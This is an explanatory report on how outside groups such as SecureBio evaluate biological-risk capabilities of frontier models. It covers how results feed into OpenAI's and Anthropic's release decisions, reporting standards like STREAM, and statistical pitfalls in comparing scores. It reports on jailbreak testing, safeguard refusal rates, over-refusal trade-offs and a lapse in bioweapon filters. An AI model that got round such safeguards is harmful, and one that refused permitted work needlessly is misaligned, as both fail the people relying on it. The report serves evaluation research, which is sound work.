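OpenAI lists external testing among its evidence for both levels, but its count of tests above the thresholds includes only the seven it ran itself. SecureBio's results appear in a separate summary after those tests. OpenAI set no indicative thresholds for the HPCT, World-Class Biology or SecureBio's agentic tests. Sol's nine-point gain on World-Class Biology could influence people's judgement but could not by itself move the model from one level to another.

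SecureBio's main conclusion, that Sol could substantially help some people with laboratory expertise, doesn't clearly match either the High or the Critical level. The High level covers novices and known threats, while the part of Critical that involves experts covers new threats. OpenAI's threat model does include experts who work on known threats, as an additional scenario that its safeguards should cover. SecureBio's finding supports including them, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the finding affected any particular safeguard.

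SecureBio also tested only Sol. The decisions to treat Terra and Luna as High were more unusual, because OpenAI had never before treated the smaller, faster models in a family as High in any category. SecureBio's results could inform those decisions only indirectly, by showing what a more capable model from the same family could do.

OpenAI's summary leaves out SecureBio's BioTIER result, the most useful outside evidence on the safeguards. Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts on BioTIER, while in OpenAI's own tests it avoided unsafe replies to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts. But it answered 98.9% of OpenAI's harmless prompts, almost the same share as on BioTIER.

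This doesn't necessarily mean either is wrong, because they used different prompts and may use different cutoffs. SecureBio ran BioTIER only after the limited release, so the result came too late for that decision. It may also have come too late for the GPT-5.6 card, which OpenAI published on 9 July.

OpenAI had already accepted a small loss of caution in exchange for fewer unnecessary refusals. GPT-5.5 had avoided unsafe replies to 95.8% of the severe prompts, slightly more than Sol, but avoided unnecessary refusals on only 91.7% of the harmless ones. OpenAI also uses real-time filters, which caught 94.8% of the biology cases in its test set. An independent measurement of how often the whole system lets dangerous requests through would have been valuable, because the acceptable loss of caution depends on that rate.

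### Anthropic's use of outside evidence

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it introduced stronger protections, called ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background develop weapons. It attributed this to the model's improving results on Anthropic's own evaluations. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic relied on a comparison with Mythos 5 and judged that the chemical and biological risk was no greater. It treated Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, and applied the same ASL-3 protections as for Claude Opus 4.8.

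Some of the evidence for these decisions comes from tests that outsiders helped write. *SecureBio*, an unofficial summary of the organisation's work on Mythos Preview, lists the virology test, the DNA-order screening task and a set of long virology tasks that SecureBio developed with Deloitte and Signature Science. Outside experts can therefore influence which abilities Anthropic measures, even if they never see the model or have any say over its level.

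There is no SecureBio report on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 22 September 2026, so the best evidence of Anthropic's recent practice concerns Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, reports that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risk, though it gave outside organisations a near-final version to assess other risks, such as autonomous behaviour.

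The review agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2, but notes that this conclusion depends mainly on expert judgement, possibly from fewer than ten people, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. It also says one automated test may have underestimated the model, because the human participants had an estimated two to ten times more resources. These criticisms don't show that the conclusion is wrong, but a second group of experts would be useful because three people can easily overlook the same thing.

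The CB-2 decision has also become a closer call. Anthropic concluded in *Claude Fable 5* that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". An outside opinion is most useful for a decision like this, on which reasonable experts could disagree.

The definition of a risk level can matter as much as the evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic reworded CB-2 between its February and August risk reports. CB-2 used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to create novel weapons, but now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic said its models might give people trying to create such weapons significant uplift but did not meet the new definition.

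Under the old wording, the same finding might have put the models over the threshold. The new wording has an advantage, because almost any good research tool helps to some extent, while evaluators can test more directly whether a model replaces an expert. But Anthropic changed the definition just as its models were getting close to the old threshold. Even perfect measurements by an outside evaluator might not have influenced this part of the decision.

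### Outside review of a company's reasoning

Outsiders can also examine the argument a company makes from its tests. SecureBio did this for the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, using an unredacted copy. SecureBio called the review "the first of its kind", as quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Reviewers who see the private evidence can check whether it supports the company's conclusion, which a benchmark score can't show.

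METR (2026) reviewed another section of the same report, on the risk from automated AI research. It published an original and an updated review, with an appendix on the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the update. This is unusually clear evidence of outsiders influencing what a developer publishes. But the review dates from May, about three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model it covers. The review could affect how Anthropic described the risk and perhaps how it handled later models, but not the decision to release Opus 4.6.

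An outside reviewer can find a flaw in a company's argument but may have no way of finding a weakness that the company itself has missed. The February report, for example, did not consider the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback as a source of risk. It later emerged that Anthropic's biological filters had not run on those platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access, and that Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse when it checked the conversations. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

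Anthropic doesn't promise a review of this kind for every report. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that the company has said it will "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of the reports, but had not done so by August.

### Has an outside biology result changed anything?

The best-documented changes are to safeguards. For GPT-5.6, four private organisations spent more than a month looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help it should refuse. Their criteria covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI showed them in real time how its filters classified each request, and says it addressed all their findings before launch. It doesn't say how many of those findings concerned biology. UK AISI also found jailbreaks that OpenAI then worked to fix, but the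 reported ones were for cybersecurity.

OpenAI credits the UK and US institutes with improvements to its safeguards, and some of their work concerned biological misuse. This is good evidence that outside biology work can change a safeguard, but the account comes from the company and gives few details.

No similar statement appears to exist for a capability test. SecureBio writes that it expects its analysis of Sol to help OpenAI deploy models that lessen the risk of misuse, but this is a hope about the future. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists seven important points about the GPT-6 Astra launch and does not mention biology.

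The other large developers provide even less evidence. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have credited an outside biology result with changing a release. However, Ho and Berg found in 2025 that automatically graded question sets made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological risk evaluations, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's, which suggests that the people who write such tests could have a lot of influence on Google.

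An outside result's effect on a release decision could easily go unnoticed. If a company already treats a model as High or CB-1, another high score can't change the level unless it is evidence of Critical or CB-2 abilities. Companies also publish their decisions without saying what they would have decided without the outside result. If SecureBio's draft had persuaded OpenAI to tighten a filter a week before launch, the system card might have described only the tighter filter. OpenAI keeps its full report on its safeguards internal because some details would help attackers.

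Disagreements inside a company are just as hard to see. Anthropic's August report included an unusual review written by Claude, which had access to internal documents and messages. According to the review, the decision to raise the company's estimate of misalignment risk had been "genuinely contested inside the company". Without the review, readers would have seen only the final rating.

On the other hand, OpenAI readily describes weaknesses it fixed because of outside testers. It would have little reason to hide a similar effect from SecureBio's tests, since disclosing it would make its safety process look better. Its silence is therefore weak evidence that the results mostly confirmed decisions it was already going to make. That confirmation still has some value, because a company's conclusion is more credible if an outsider with access to the model reached a similar one.

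### What laws and agreements require

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closest to requiring outside tests. Companies that sign it agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, which are dangers serious enough to affect all of society. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in this category. The Code makes exceptions if a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The second exception could matter in biology, where there are few evaluators.

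Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An audit differs from a model evaluation because an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own framework without testing a model on biology. An auditor registry, such as California's, can help companies find an auditor, but it doesn't by itself require them to have a model tested.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company would face no legal penalty under it for releasing a model without an outside biology test.

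Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely computing and access to models. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* says the lab will first work on detecting biological threats and developing vaccines and treatments. That could reduce the harm from an outbreak whatever its cause, but the plans do not mention testing models before release.

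## What should an evaluation report contain?

Outsiders can't rerun a private test on an unreleased model, so they usually have to rely on a published report. The developer may write it, as OpenAI does in its system cards, or the outside evaluator may publish its own. If a report gives only a score, readers can't tell which version of the model earned it, how many questions the model refused or how well an expert would have done. Several groups have therefore proposed standards for what these reports should include.

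### The STREAM standard

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is the most detailed of these standards for biology. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They revised their draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Two of the paper's eight authors worked at SecureBio, so it helped write a standard that readers can use to judge its own reports.

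A report gets one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting only its minimum requirement, and no points otherwise. Of the 28 criteria, 20 apply to a multiple-response test with a human baseline, such as the HPCT. For WCB, 23 apply when an AI model marks the answers, because the report must then also describe the grader.

The points measure only how informative a report is. A developer could get full marks for reporting on a badly designed test or a dangerous model, as long as readers have enough information to see the problem. All the information also has to be in one document, so a developer that uses a published test can't leave out the human scores just because they appear in the original paper.

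Three criteria cover threat relevance, or how the test relates to a particular danger. The report should say who might misuse the model, what they might make and which of the model's abilities would help them. It should also say which scores would suggest the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose those scores before the test. A developer that chose its threshold afterwards could set it just above the model's result. Readers also need a sample question, with dangerous details removed if necessary, because it often shows the difficulty better than a description does.

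Nine criteria cover the test's design and scoring. Readers need to know the number of questions, their format and the scoring rule. The scoring rule matters because all-or-nothing scoring can produce a much lower score than partial credit for the same answers. If the developer used only some of the questions, it should explain how it chose them. The report should also say who wrote the answer key, who checked it and what happened to disputed questions.

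For free-text answers, the report should describe the graders and how often they agreed. If an AI model marked the answers, the report should also state whether anyone compared its marks with a human's. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which AI graders recognised answers from their own model family and marked them more generously. This is a good reason to compare AI and human marks for Reflection's WCB results, because most of the jurors marked their own answers.

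Three more criteria cover elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. The report should identify the version tested, the safeguards in place, and the prompts, tools and computing limits. A model's name may not identify the version. For example, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 but kept the July version in two of its products, so the name can now refer to either.

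If the evaluators tested a different version from the one the public gets, the report should estimate how much the two differ in ability. Removing safeguards doesn't always make a model look more capable. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI report in which the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests.

Under the criteria on performance, a report should give the highest score as well as the average, because a user who keeps trying may need only one good answer. It should also give the number of runs, a margin of error and any results under other conditions. In an invented example from the paper, a model scores 47.3% with the standard set-up, 52.6% with better supporting software, and 63.7% if it also gets more computing power and the evaluators count the best of five attempts. A developer that had to report only one of these scores could choose whichever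 suited its argument.

If a report compares a model with a human baseline, readers need to know how many people took part, how the evaluators recruited them, what qualifications they had, what they scored, and how much time, help and pay they got. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a model described as "better than experts" only outscored a few people who were rushed or worked in a different field.

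If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why and offer another comparison, such as the score of a leading model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models with each other can have a "ratcheting" effect. If each new model seems acceptable because it is only slightly more capable than the last, people may not notice when models reach a dangerous level of capability.

Five criteria cover interpretation. The developer should state its conclusion about risk, how much each test contributed to it and what results would have changed it. OpenAI didn't say how many of its four High thresholds GPT-5.6 would have had to pass. A one-sentence rule such as "three tests out of five" would be enough under STREAM.

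The developer should also predict how much the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. For an open-weight model, which a developer can't withdraw, the prediction should cover 12 to 24 months. The developer should report any notable disagreements about the results. It should also report how long its staff had to consider the results before release, because a team with only a day or two can easily miss something.

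The paper includes a three-page template to make the standard easier to use. A report needs to give some information, such as the threat model and the overall conclusion, only once, but it has to give the number of questions for each test. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators fill in the parts they know best, such as how they built the test. They wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. They call the standard version 1 and expect to revise it as evaluation methods improve.

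### AEF-1 and guidance from public institutes

STREAM is mainly for developers' reports, while AEF-1 is for outside evaluators and also has rules on access and independence. To follow AEF-1, SecureBio says it reports which tests it ran, the software, tools and settings it used, the results, the dates of access, and how any lack of access probably affected its judgement of the risk. In future it will also report which tests are private, shared with collaborators or public, which will help readers judge whether a developer could have seen the questions in advance.

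*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), is shorter and covers all kinds of AI evaluation. It recommends that evaluators explain at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends more detail when the system could do more harm.

ISED is especially clear about margins of error. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, it would probably score between 74% and 89% on a different set of similar questions. SecureBio's much smaller margins for GPT-5.5 appear to cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions. STREAM lets evaluators choose the measure, so either kind of margin could meet its criterion, and evaluators should state which one they used.

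The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union, has published a guide to running automated tests called *Best Practice*. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators record how much reasoning the model could do, whether its safeguards were on and why, how many times it attempted each question, and every change they made to the prompts. It also recommends numbering each version of a test, which would help with the VCT because its published scores come from several different sets of questions.

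The guide also advises evaluators to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another. Otherwise, they might choose prompts that happen to suit the scored questions. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20–30% of the questions for the final score. For the HPCT, that would leave only 20 to 30 questions, too few for a useful result. SecureBio could instead adjust its prompts on the MBCT, which has the same format, and keep the whole HPCT for the final score. A report should say which questions the evaluators used to adjust their prompts.

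All four documents call for evaluators to identify the model and its settings and to describe the method. AEF-1 and ISED also call for them to disclose their ties to the developer. STREAM requires developers to disclose any part they played in writing the test, but none of its 28 criteria covers who paid for it, so a report could get full marks without mentioning that the developer paid the evaluator.

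The documents also differ on interpretation. STREAM requires a report to state a conclusion about risk and what would overturn it, while the International Network's guide does not cover interpreting results. ISED warns that overly rigid standards could encourage gaming. STREAM's requirements for specific facts are meant to prevent this. A developer can write that it "carefully validated" an answer key without having done much, but it is harder to give the number of independent reviewers and rejected questions. A biology report would do best to follow STREAM and add AEF-1's rules on funding and redaction.

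### Two accounts of the GPT-5.6 Sol tests

SecureBio summarised its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in a blog post and linked to a technical report that it says contains all the scores and a full description of its methods. OpenAI summarised the results in four paragraphs of its system card. Details missing from the blog post may be in the technical report, but many readers will see only one of the two summaries.

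The table compares them on some of the information that STREAM, AEF-1 and ISED ask for about the four knowledge tests.

| Information | OpenAI's summary | SecureBio's post |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Two checkpoints and a railfree version, but not which one earned each score | A checkpoint "stated to be the representative launch candidate", and its railfree version |
| Safeguards | Content filters off | Content filters off |
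| Harness | Not given | Results with and without Codex |
| Scores | Best result on each of the four tests | Three tests, rounded, with no HPCT score |
| Number of questions | Not given | Not given |
| Runs and margins of error | Not given | At least ten runs for WCB, no margins in the text |
| Share of questions refused | Not given | Not given |
| Comparison with experts | Not given | Sol beat every expert, but no expert scores |
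| Who paid for the testing | Not given | Not given |

OpenAI's figures come from what it calls the "strongest reported configurations". Reporting the best result is reasonable if the aim is to avoid underestimating the model. But the four scores may come from different versions, so together they may not describe any model that someone could use. OpenAI could have made clear which version earned each score with a table of 12 scores, one for each of the three versions on each of the four tests.

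Three of OpenAI's scores may all come from the launch candidate without Codex. In SecureBio's post, Sol without Codex scored about 54% on the VCT, 60% on the MBCT and 68% on WCB, which match OpenAI's figures after rounding. The post has no similar figure for the HPCT, so OpenAI's 68.4% could be from the railfree version or another checkpoint.

OpenAI's summary says that either Sol or its railfree version achieved the highest scores so far on "several" benchmarks, but doesn't name them. SecureBio reports that the launch candidate set records on the VCT, MBCT and WCB, but not on the HPCT, the test most directly concerned with dangerous viruses. Someone who read only OpenAI's summary might assume that Sol had set a record on all four tests.

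Sol could have missed the record without knowing less about those viruses than an earlier model. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 had both beaten GPT-5.5 on the HPCT when refusals were left out, but each had refused a large part of the test. If one of them still held the record, Sol may have scored lower only because it answered questions that the other model refused. To tell, readers would need the refusal rates and the previous record, which neither account gives.

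OpenAI's summary also leaves out several of SecureBio's findings about what Sol would and wouldn't do, including its refusals on the protein-design and DNA-screening tasks, its BioTIER result, and the potentially hazardous information it occasionally gave in conversation when the filters were off. Someone who read only the summary would learn what the strongest versions could do but very little about how the safeguards performed.

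Someone who read only SecureBio's post would learn that Sol beat every expert on the HPCT, but not whether it answered 40% or 90% of the questions correctly. They would also not see the railfree version's 85% on ReproBAIT, because the post gives only the launch candidate's 82%.

OpenAI describes its own virology test much more fully in the same system card. It gives the number of questions, the format, the scoring rule, the number of experts, their average score and how it chose the threshold. OpenAI used 350 questions but took its threshold from experts who had answered questions from the original set of 322. The card doesn't discuss whether the extra questions were equally difficult, which STREAM would require.

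SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report is a better example for outside evaluators. For each of the four knowledge tests, SecureBio gives the score, margin of error, refusal rate and the model's rank among the experts. It also gives the dates of access and the reasoning setting. Readers can use the refusal rates to resolve an apparent contradiction, since SecureBio says GPT-5.5 had the second-highest WCB score but lists three models with higher refusal-corrected scores. If refusals count as failures, only one of the three, GPT-5.2 Pro, still roughly matches GPT-5.5.

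Even this report omits how many experts took each test, how long they had, and how many questions the HPCT contains. SecureBio could add these details in a few sentences without revealing anything dangerous.

### What evaluators should withhold

Some parts of a biology evaluation should stay private, including the questions and answers about dangerous viruses, any hazardous methods the model suggested, and the prompts that got past its safeguards. ISED recommends describing how the evaluators created and checked such questions, and perhaps publishing invented examples of them. McCaslin and colleagues also accept a real question with the dangerous parts removed. Their sample omits the virus's name and the laboratory steps but keeps the answer's approximate length and the question's difficulty relative to the rest of the test.

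Other information is almost always safe to publish, including the number of questions and experts, the model's general settings, the overall refusal rate, the margins of error and the design of the human baseline. None of it would help someone make a weapon. More detailed breakdowns need some care, because refusal rates by subject could show an attacker where a model is most willing to help. BioTIER handled this well by not naming the subject on which many models were weak.

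Evaluators should also say whether the information they removed affects their conclusions, as AEF-1 requires. Readers can still follow the argument if a report leaves out the names of two viruses but includes all the scores. If it leaves out the one task that persuaded the evaluators that a model was dangerous, readers have to take the conclusion on trust, and the evaluators should tell them so.

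SecureBio decides what is too hazardous to publish by comparing the material with the prompts that BioTIER says models should refuse, consulting outside experts and officials, or both. The prompts make its decisions more consistent, but SecureBio wrote them. An outside opinion would be especially useful when a redaction affects the conclusion.

Developers may worry that a fuller report could teach attackers how evaluators got the best biology results from a model, or show competitors how the developer's proprietary software works. These are good reasons to keep some details out of a public report, but a developer can still share them in confidence.

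Under STREAM, a report loses no points for omitting sensitive details if the developer gives them to an independent organisation, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that organisation's statement about them. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developers who have to fix any weaknesses. METR (2026) also sees value in letting developers share technical details that the recipient can't pass on.

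This reassures readers more if the independent organisation says that it examined the methods and believes they brought out the model's full ability, because it can be held to that judgement. Saying only that it has seen the methods confirms no more than that the developer shared them. The organisation needs enough time and expertise to reach a judgement, and the freedom to publish it if the developer disagrees.

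Confidential sharing works well for dangerous prompts and private software. It doesn't justify leaving out the number of runs or the refusal rate, since publishing them would help neither an attacker nor a competitor. OpenAI could have reported both for all four of SecureBio's tests in one small table.

### What to look for in a report

- The exact version of the model, whether the public gets the same one, and when the evaluators had access to it
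- The safeguards in place and the share of questions the model refused
- The number of questions, the scoring rule and who or what marked the answers
- The harness, tools and reasoning setting, with a separate score for each configuration
- The number of runs and what the margin of error measures
- The number of experts, what they scored and how long they had
- The results that would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer chose them in advance
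- Who paid for the testing
- What the evaluators removed and whether it affects the conclusion

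## How can scores be compared from one model generation to the next?

In April 2026, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World-Class Biology (WCB). In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card listed GPT-5.5's score on the same test as 59.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.3%, a gain of 15.1 points over the first figure or 8.6 points over the second. Its gain over GPT-5.2 Pro, which had the highest refusal-corrected score in April at 63.2%, is 5.1 points.

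Neither OpenAI's card nor SecureBio's summary of the Sol tests gives a reason for the change. SecureBio also puts Sol about nine points above GPT-5.5, so the higher figure probably comes from SecureBio's own testing rather than a mistake in OpenAI's card.

The most likely explanation is that SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 again after its release. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card says that the checkpoints SecureBio tested in April differed slightly from the released model, and that SecureBio planned to rerun its tests on the released version. UK AISI's results for GPT-5.5 also changed between the two cards, from one completed simulated cyberattack in ten attempts in April to two in ten in July. But nobody has confirmed that the 59.7% comes from a rerun, and 6.5 points is a lot for a slight difference between versions.

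Refusals alone can't explain the change. GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% of the questions in April. Even if SecureBio counted every refusal as a failure and the model would otherwise have answered all of those questions correctly, its score would have risen only to 58.1%. A different harness could explain the change but isn't very likely to, because Sol scored about 68% on WCB both with and without Codex. SecureBio used the "xhigh" reasoning setting in April, but neither organisation gives the setting used for the later figure.

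The grading could also have changed. On a test of 96 questions, 6.5 points is about six answers, so a slightly more lenient grader or a few corrected rubrics would be enough to explain the difference. Such a change should have raised other models' scores too. If GPT-5.2 Pro had also gained 6.5 points, it would have reached 69.7% and beaten Sol, but SecureBio says Sol beat every model it had previously tested on WCB. This is some evidence against a change in grading, unless SecureBio compared Sol with GPT-5.2 Pro's old score or counted the older model's refusals as failures.

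The cause is undisclosed, but 8.6 points is the best of the three estimates. SecureBio used about the same figure in its own comparison of the two models, and it had the information to choose a suitable score for GPT-5.5. The other two estimates compare Sol with scores from April, when SecureBio may have used different settings.

### What the margin of error leaves out

SecureBio reported GPT-5.5's April score as 53.2%, plus or minus 0.6 points, but did not say what the margin covers. As with the HPCT, the margin is too narrow to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so it almost certainly describes variation between repeated runs.

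SecureBio ran the test at least ten times. If the 0.6-point margin is a standard error (the typical size of the error in an average), then single runs differed from the average by about 1.9 points (0.6 × √10), or roughly two questions. GPT-5.5 must have got mostly the same questions right each time. Ten more runs would make the margin smaller, but they would reveal very little about how the model would do on 96 other questions of the same kind.

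GPT-5.2 Pro's margin is much wider, at 3.8 points. If that is the standard error over ten runs, single runs typically differed from the average by 12 points, which is hard to believe. SecureBio may have run GPT-5.2 Pro fewer times, although the caption of its WCB chart gives at least ten runs.

To estimate the uncertainty from the choice of questions, suppose that the questions are a random sample from all the questions that experts could have written. A model that gets a share p of n questions right then has a standard error of at most

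√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is about 4.7 points for Sol's 68.3% on 96 questions and 5.0 points for GPT-5.5's 59.7%. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(4.7² + 5.0²), or 6.9 points, which gives the 8.6-point gain a 95% range of about −5 to 22 points. Someone with only these two scores couldn't rule out that the models are equally good at this kind of biology.

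The same calculation for the other tests gives the following results, using GPT-5.5's April scores and Sol's best ones:

| Test | Questions | Gain from GPT-5.5 to Sol | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | 1.5 points | 3.9 points |
| MBCT | 200 | 3.8 points | 4.9 points |
| HPCT | 100 | 3.7 points | 6.7 points |
| WCB, April score for GPT-5.5 | 96 | 15.1 points | 7.0 points |
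| WCB, later score for GPT-5.5 | 96 | 8.6 points | 6.9 points |

Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on all four tests, which is better evidence of improvement than any single gain. If the two models were equally good and the tests were independent, Sol would score higher on all four one time in 16. But OpenAI listed Sol's best result from several configurations, which gave Sol an advantage over GPT-5.5. On the HPCT, Sol scored between 66.5% and 68.4% depending on the configuration, so about half of its 3.7-point gain could come from reporting the best configuration.

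The formula gives a maximum because it treats each answer as either right or wrong. Averages over ten runs include questions that the model gets right only some of the time, which makes the scores vary less. On WCB, however, the questions are not independent, because all 96 come from 46 research scenarios. If a model always got either all or none of a scenario's questions right, the test would be equivalent to at most 46 independent questions, and the standard error of Sol's score would be at least 6.9 points instead of 4.7.

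If the conditions were the same, Sol clearly did better than GPT-5.5 on these 96 questions, because the difference between their scores is many times larger than the variation between runs. But the questions are mainly useful as evidence of a model's rare biological knowledge in general, and the main source of uncertainty about that is the choice of questions.

### Comparing models question by question

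The standard errors in the table are probably too large, because both models took the same test. A question that is hard for GPT-5.5 will usually also be hard for Sol, so an unusually difficult set of questions would lower both scores and leave the difference about the same. A paired comparison accounts for this by comparing the two models' results on each question.

Suppose two models each take a 96-question test once, and the newer one gets eight more questions right, a gain of 8.3 percentage points. It could have got ten questions right that the older model missed, and missed two that the older model got right. If the models were equally good, each of these 12 questions would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as ten to two would happen only about 4% of the time. This result would therefore be fairly good evidence that the newer model is better.

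The same net gain of eight correct answers could also come from 24 new correct answers and 16 new mistakes. Forty coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 27% of the time, so this would be weak evidence that the newer model is better.

Let b be the share of questions that only the newer model gets right, and c the share that only the older model gets right. The gain is b − c, and its standard error is

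√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

This comes to 3.5 points in the first case and 6.5 in the second. The published scores would be identical in both.

Outsiders can't do this calculation for WCB because SecureBio reports only overall scores, to stop developers from training on particular questions. But SecureBio could safely publish b and c, because they show how often two models disagreed but not on which questions.

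The counts would also show how the model's answers had changed. A model with 24 new correct answers and 16 new mistakes has changed much more than its average score suggests. If the new correct answers are mostly about dual-use material and the new mistakes mostly about harmless biology, the risk could rise even though the score has barely moved.

### When the conditions change

The paired comparison works only if both models took the test under the same conditions. Otherwise, it may give a precise estimate of the effect of the changed conditions rather than of the difference between the models.

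The harness matters most for agentic tests. In April, SecureBio ran ABC-Bench in the same general-purpose harness for every model. When it later tested Sol before release, it also used OpenAI's own Codex for some tests. A gain from GPT-5.5 in the general harness to Sol in Codex could come from the model, the harness or how well they work together. OpenAI thinks the set-up matters enough that it gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors. Scoring decisions can matter as much. METR found that its measurement of how long a software task Sol could complete depended heavily on one of them.

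An evaluator can compare two models fairly by using the same harness for both, which isolates the change in the model, or by using the best available harness for each, which shows what a capable user could get from each generation. The comparison is unfair when the evaluator uses an old general harness for the older model and a specially adapted one for the newer model.

Reasoning effort raises the same problem. OpenAI now plots many of its scores as curves against reasoning effort, because a model usually does better with more reasoning. In an invented example, an older model scores 50% at medium effort and 58% at its highest setting, while a newer one scores 56% and 60%. The gain is six points at medium effort and two at the highest setting. Comparing the newer model's score at the highest setting with the older model's score at medium effort would give a gain of ten points.

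Scores from two model generations may not be comparable even at the same reasoning setting, because "high" can mean more reasoning in one generation than in the next. OpenAI notes that the length of a model's reasoning may change during training even at the same requested effort. Evaluators should therefore report the setting and either the amount of text the models generated or the cost. OpenAI ran the safety tests for the August version of Sol at the lowest reasoning settings to measure what the vast majority of users experience. A capability score from a high setting would describe a model that reasons for much longer than it did in those safety tests.

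Changes in how often models refuse can look like changes in knowledge. GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16% of WCB, so its score of 63.2% falls to about 53% if refusals count as failures. Sol leads it by 5.1 points if refusals are excluded and by as much as 15 if they count as failures. The fairest comparison uses only the questions that both models answered, or railfree versions of both models. The US institute CAISI made a similar comparison for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, CAISI tested a version with reduced refusals and found no broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security over a helpful-only version of GPT-5. The card includes no scores from this test, but refusals could not easily have hidden a large difference between the two models.

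The date of a test also matters, because SecureBio found that BioTIER scores can change from one day to the next.

Thresholds can also change between system cards, so "below the threshold" may not mean the same thing in two consecutive cards. In the GPT-5.5 card in April, OpenAI proposed thresholds of 50% for its protein-binding test and an 80% win rate over existing software for its DNA-design test. In the GPT-5.6 card in July, these were 30% and 90%. A model that beat the software 85% of the time would have crossed the DNA-design threshold in April but not in July.

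### When the questions change

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that developers had tested o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on an early variant of the VCT with slightly different questions. OpenAI also used a different set for the GPT-5.6 family, which had 350 questions, while the final version has 322.

Sol scored 55.5% in OpenAI's run and 53.5% in SecureBio's. If OpenAI's 350 questions include all 322 of SecureBio's, and Sol did equally well on those in both runs, then it got about 172 of the 322 right and 194 of the 350. That leaves about 22 correct answers on the 28 extra questions, or 79%. The extra questions may be much easier for Sol than the rest, but small differences in settings seem at least as likely to explain the gap. OpenAI could settle this by reporting Sol's score on the original 322 questions.

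A test can also become easier if its questions or answers get into a model's training data. If ten WCB questions leaked and a new model memorised the answers, including five it would otherwise have got wrong, its score would rise by 5.2 points. That is about equal to Sol's lead over GPT-5.2 Pro, although nothing suggests that such a leak has happened.

If a search engine finds one of SecureBio's canary strings on a public website, a copy of the test has probably leaked. Developers can also search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. Neither method works if someone copies a question without the string or describes it from memory in an online forum.

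A holdout set can help with those cases. It consists of questions that SecureBio doesn't share with any outside organisation, including companies that license the rest of the test. SecureBio regularly tests models on these questions and compares the scores with those on the shared questions. A model that has memorised the shared questions should do noticeably worse on the holdout set.

A small holdout set can reveal only a large leak. If a model scored 70% on 100 shared questions and 60% on 30 held-out ones, the standard error of the difference would be about ten points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The held-out questions might also be harder. An evaluator can check this by giving both sets to an older model from before the suspected leak. If that model shows the same gap, the held-out questions are probably harder, but if it scores equally well on both sets, a leak becomes more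 likely. SecureBio doesn't publish the size of its holdout sets or the results on them, so readers don't know how large a leak it would notice.

Even a holdout set is not completely secret. To test a model that runs on a developer's servers, SecureBio has to send it the questions, though not the answers, and rely on the developer to respect the ban on training with those questions.

### When a test stops separating models

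A test is saturated when it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. This had happened to most public biology tests by 2025. Ho and Berg found that models mostly scored below experts on these tests in early 2023, but quickly outscored them and approached perfect scores. Of the three public tests that developers used most often, Ho and Berg considered all but the VCT largely saturated.

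If two models score 97% and 98% on a test, the second could be slightly or much better, because the test has almost no questions left that could show the difference. An evaluator who looked only at that test might conclude that progress had stopped.

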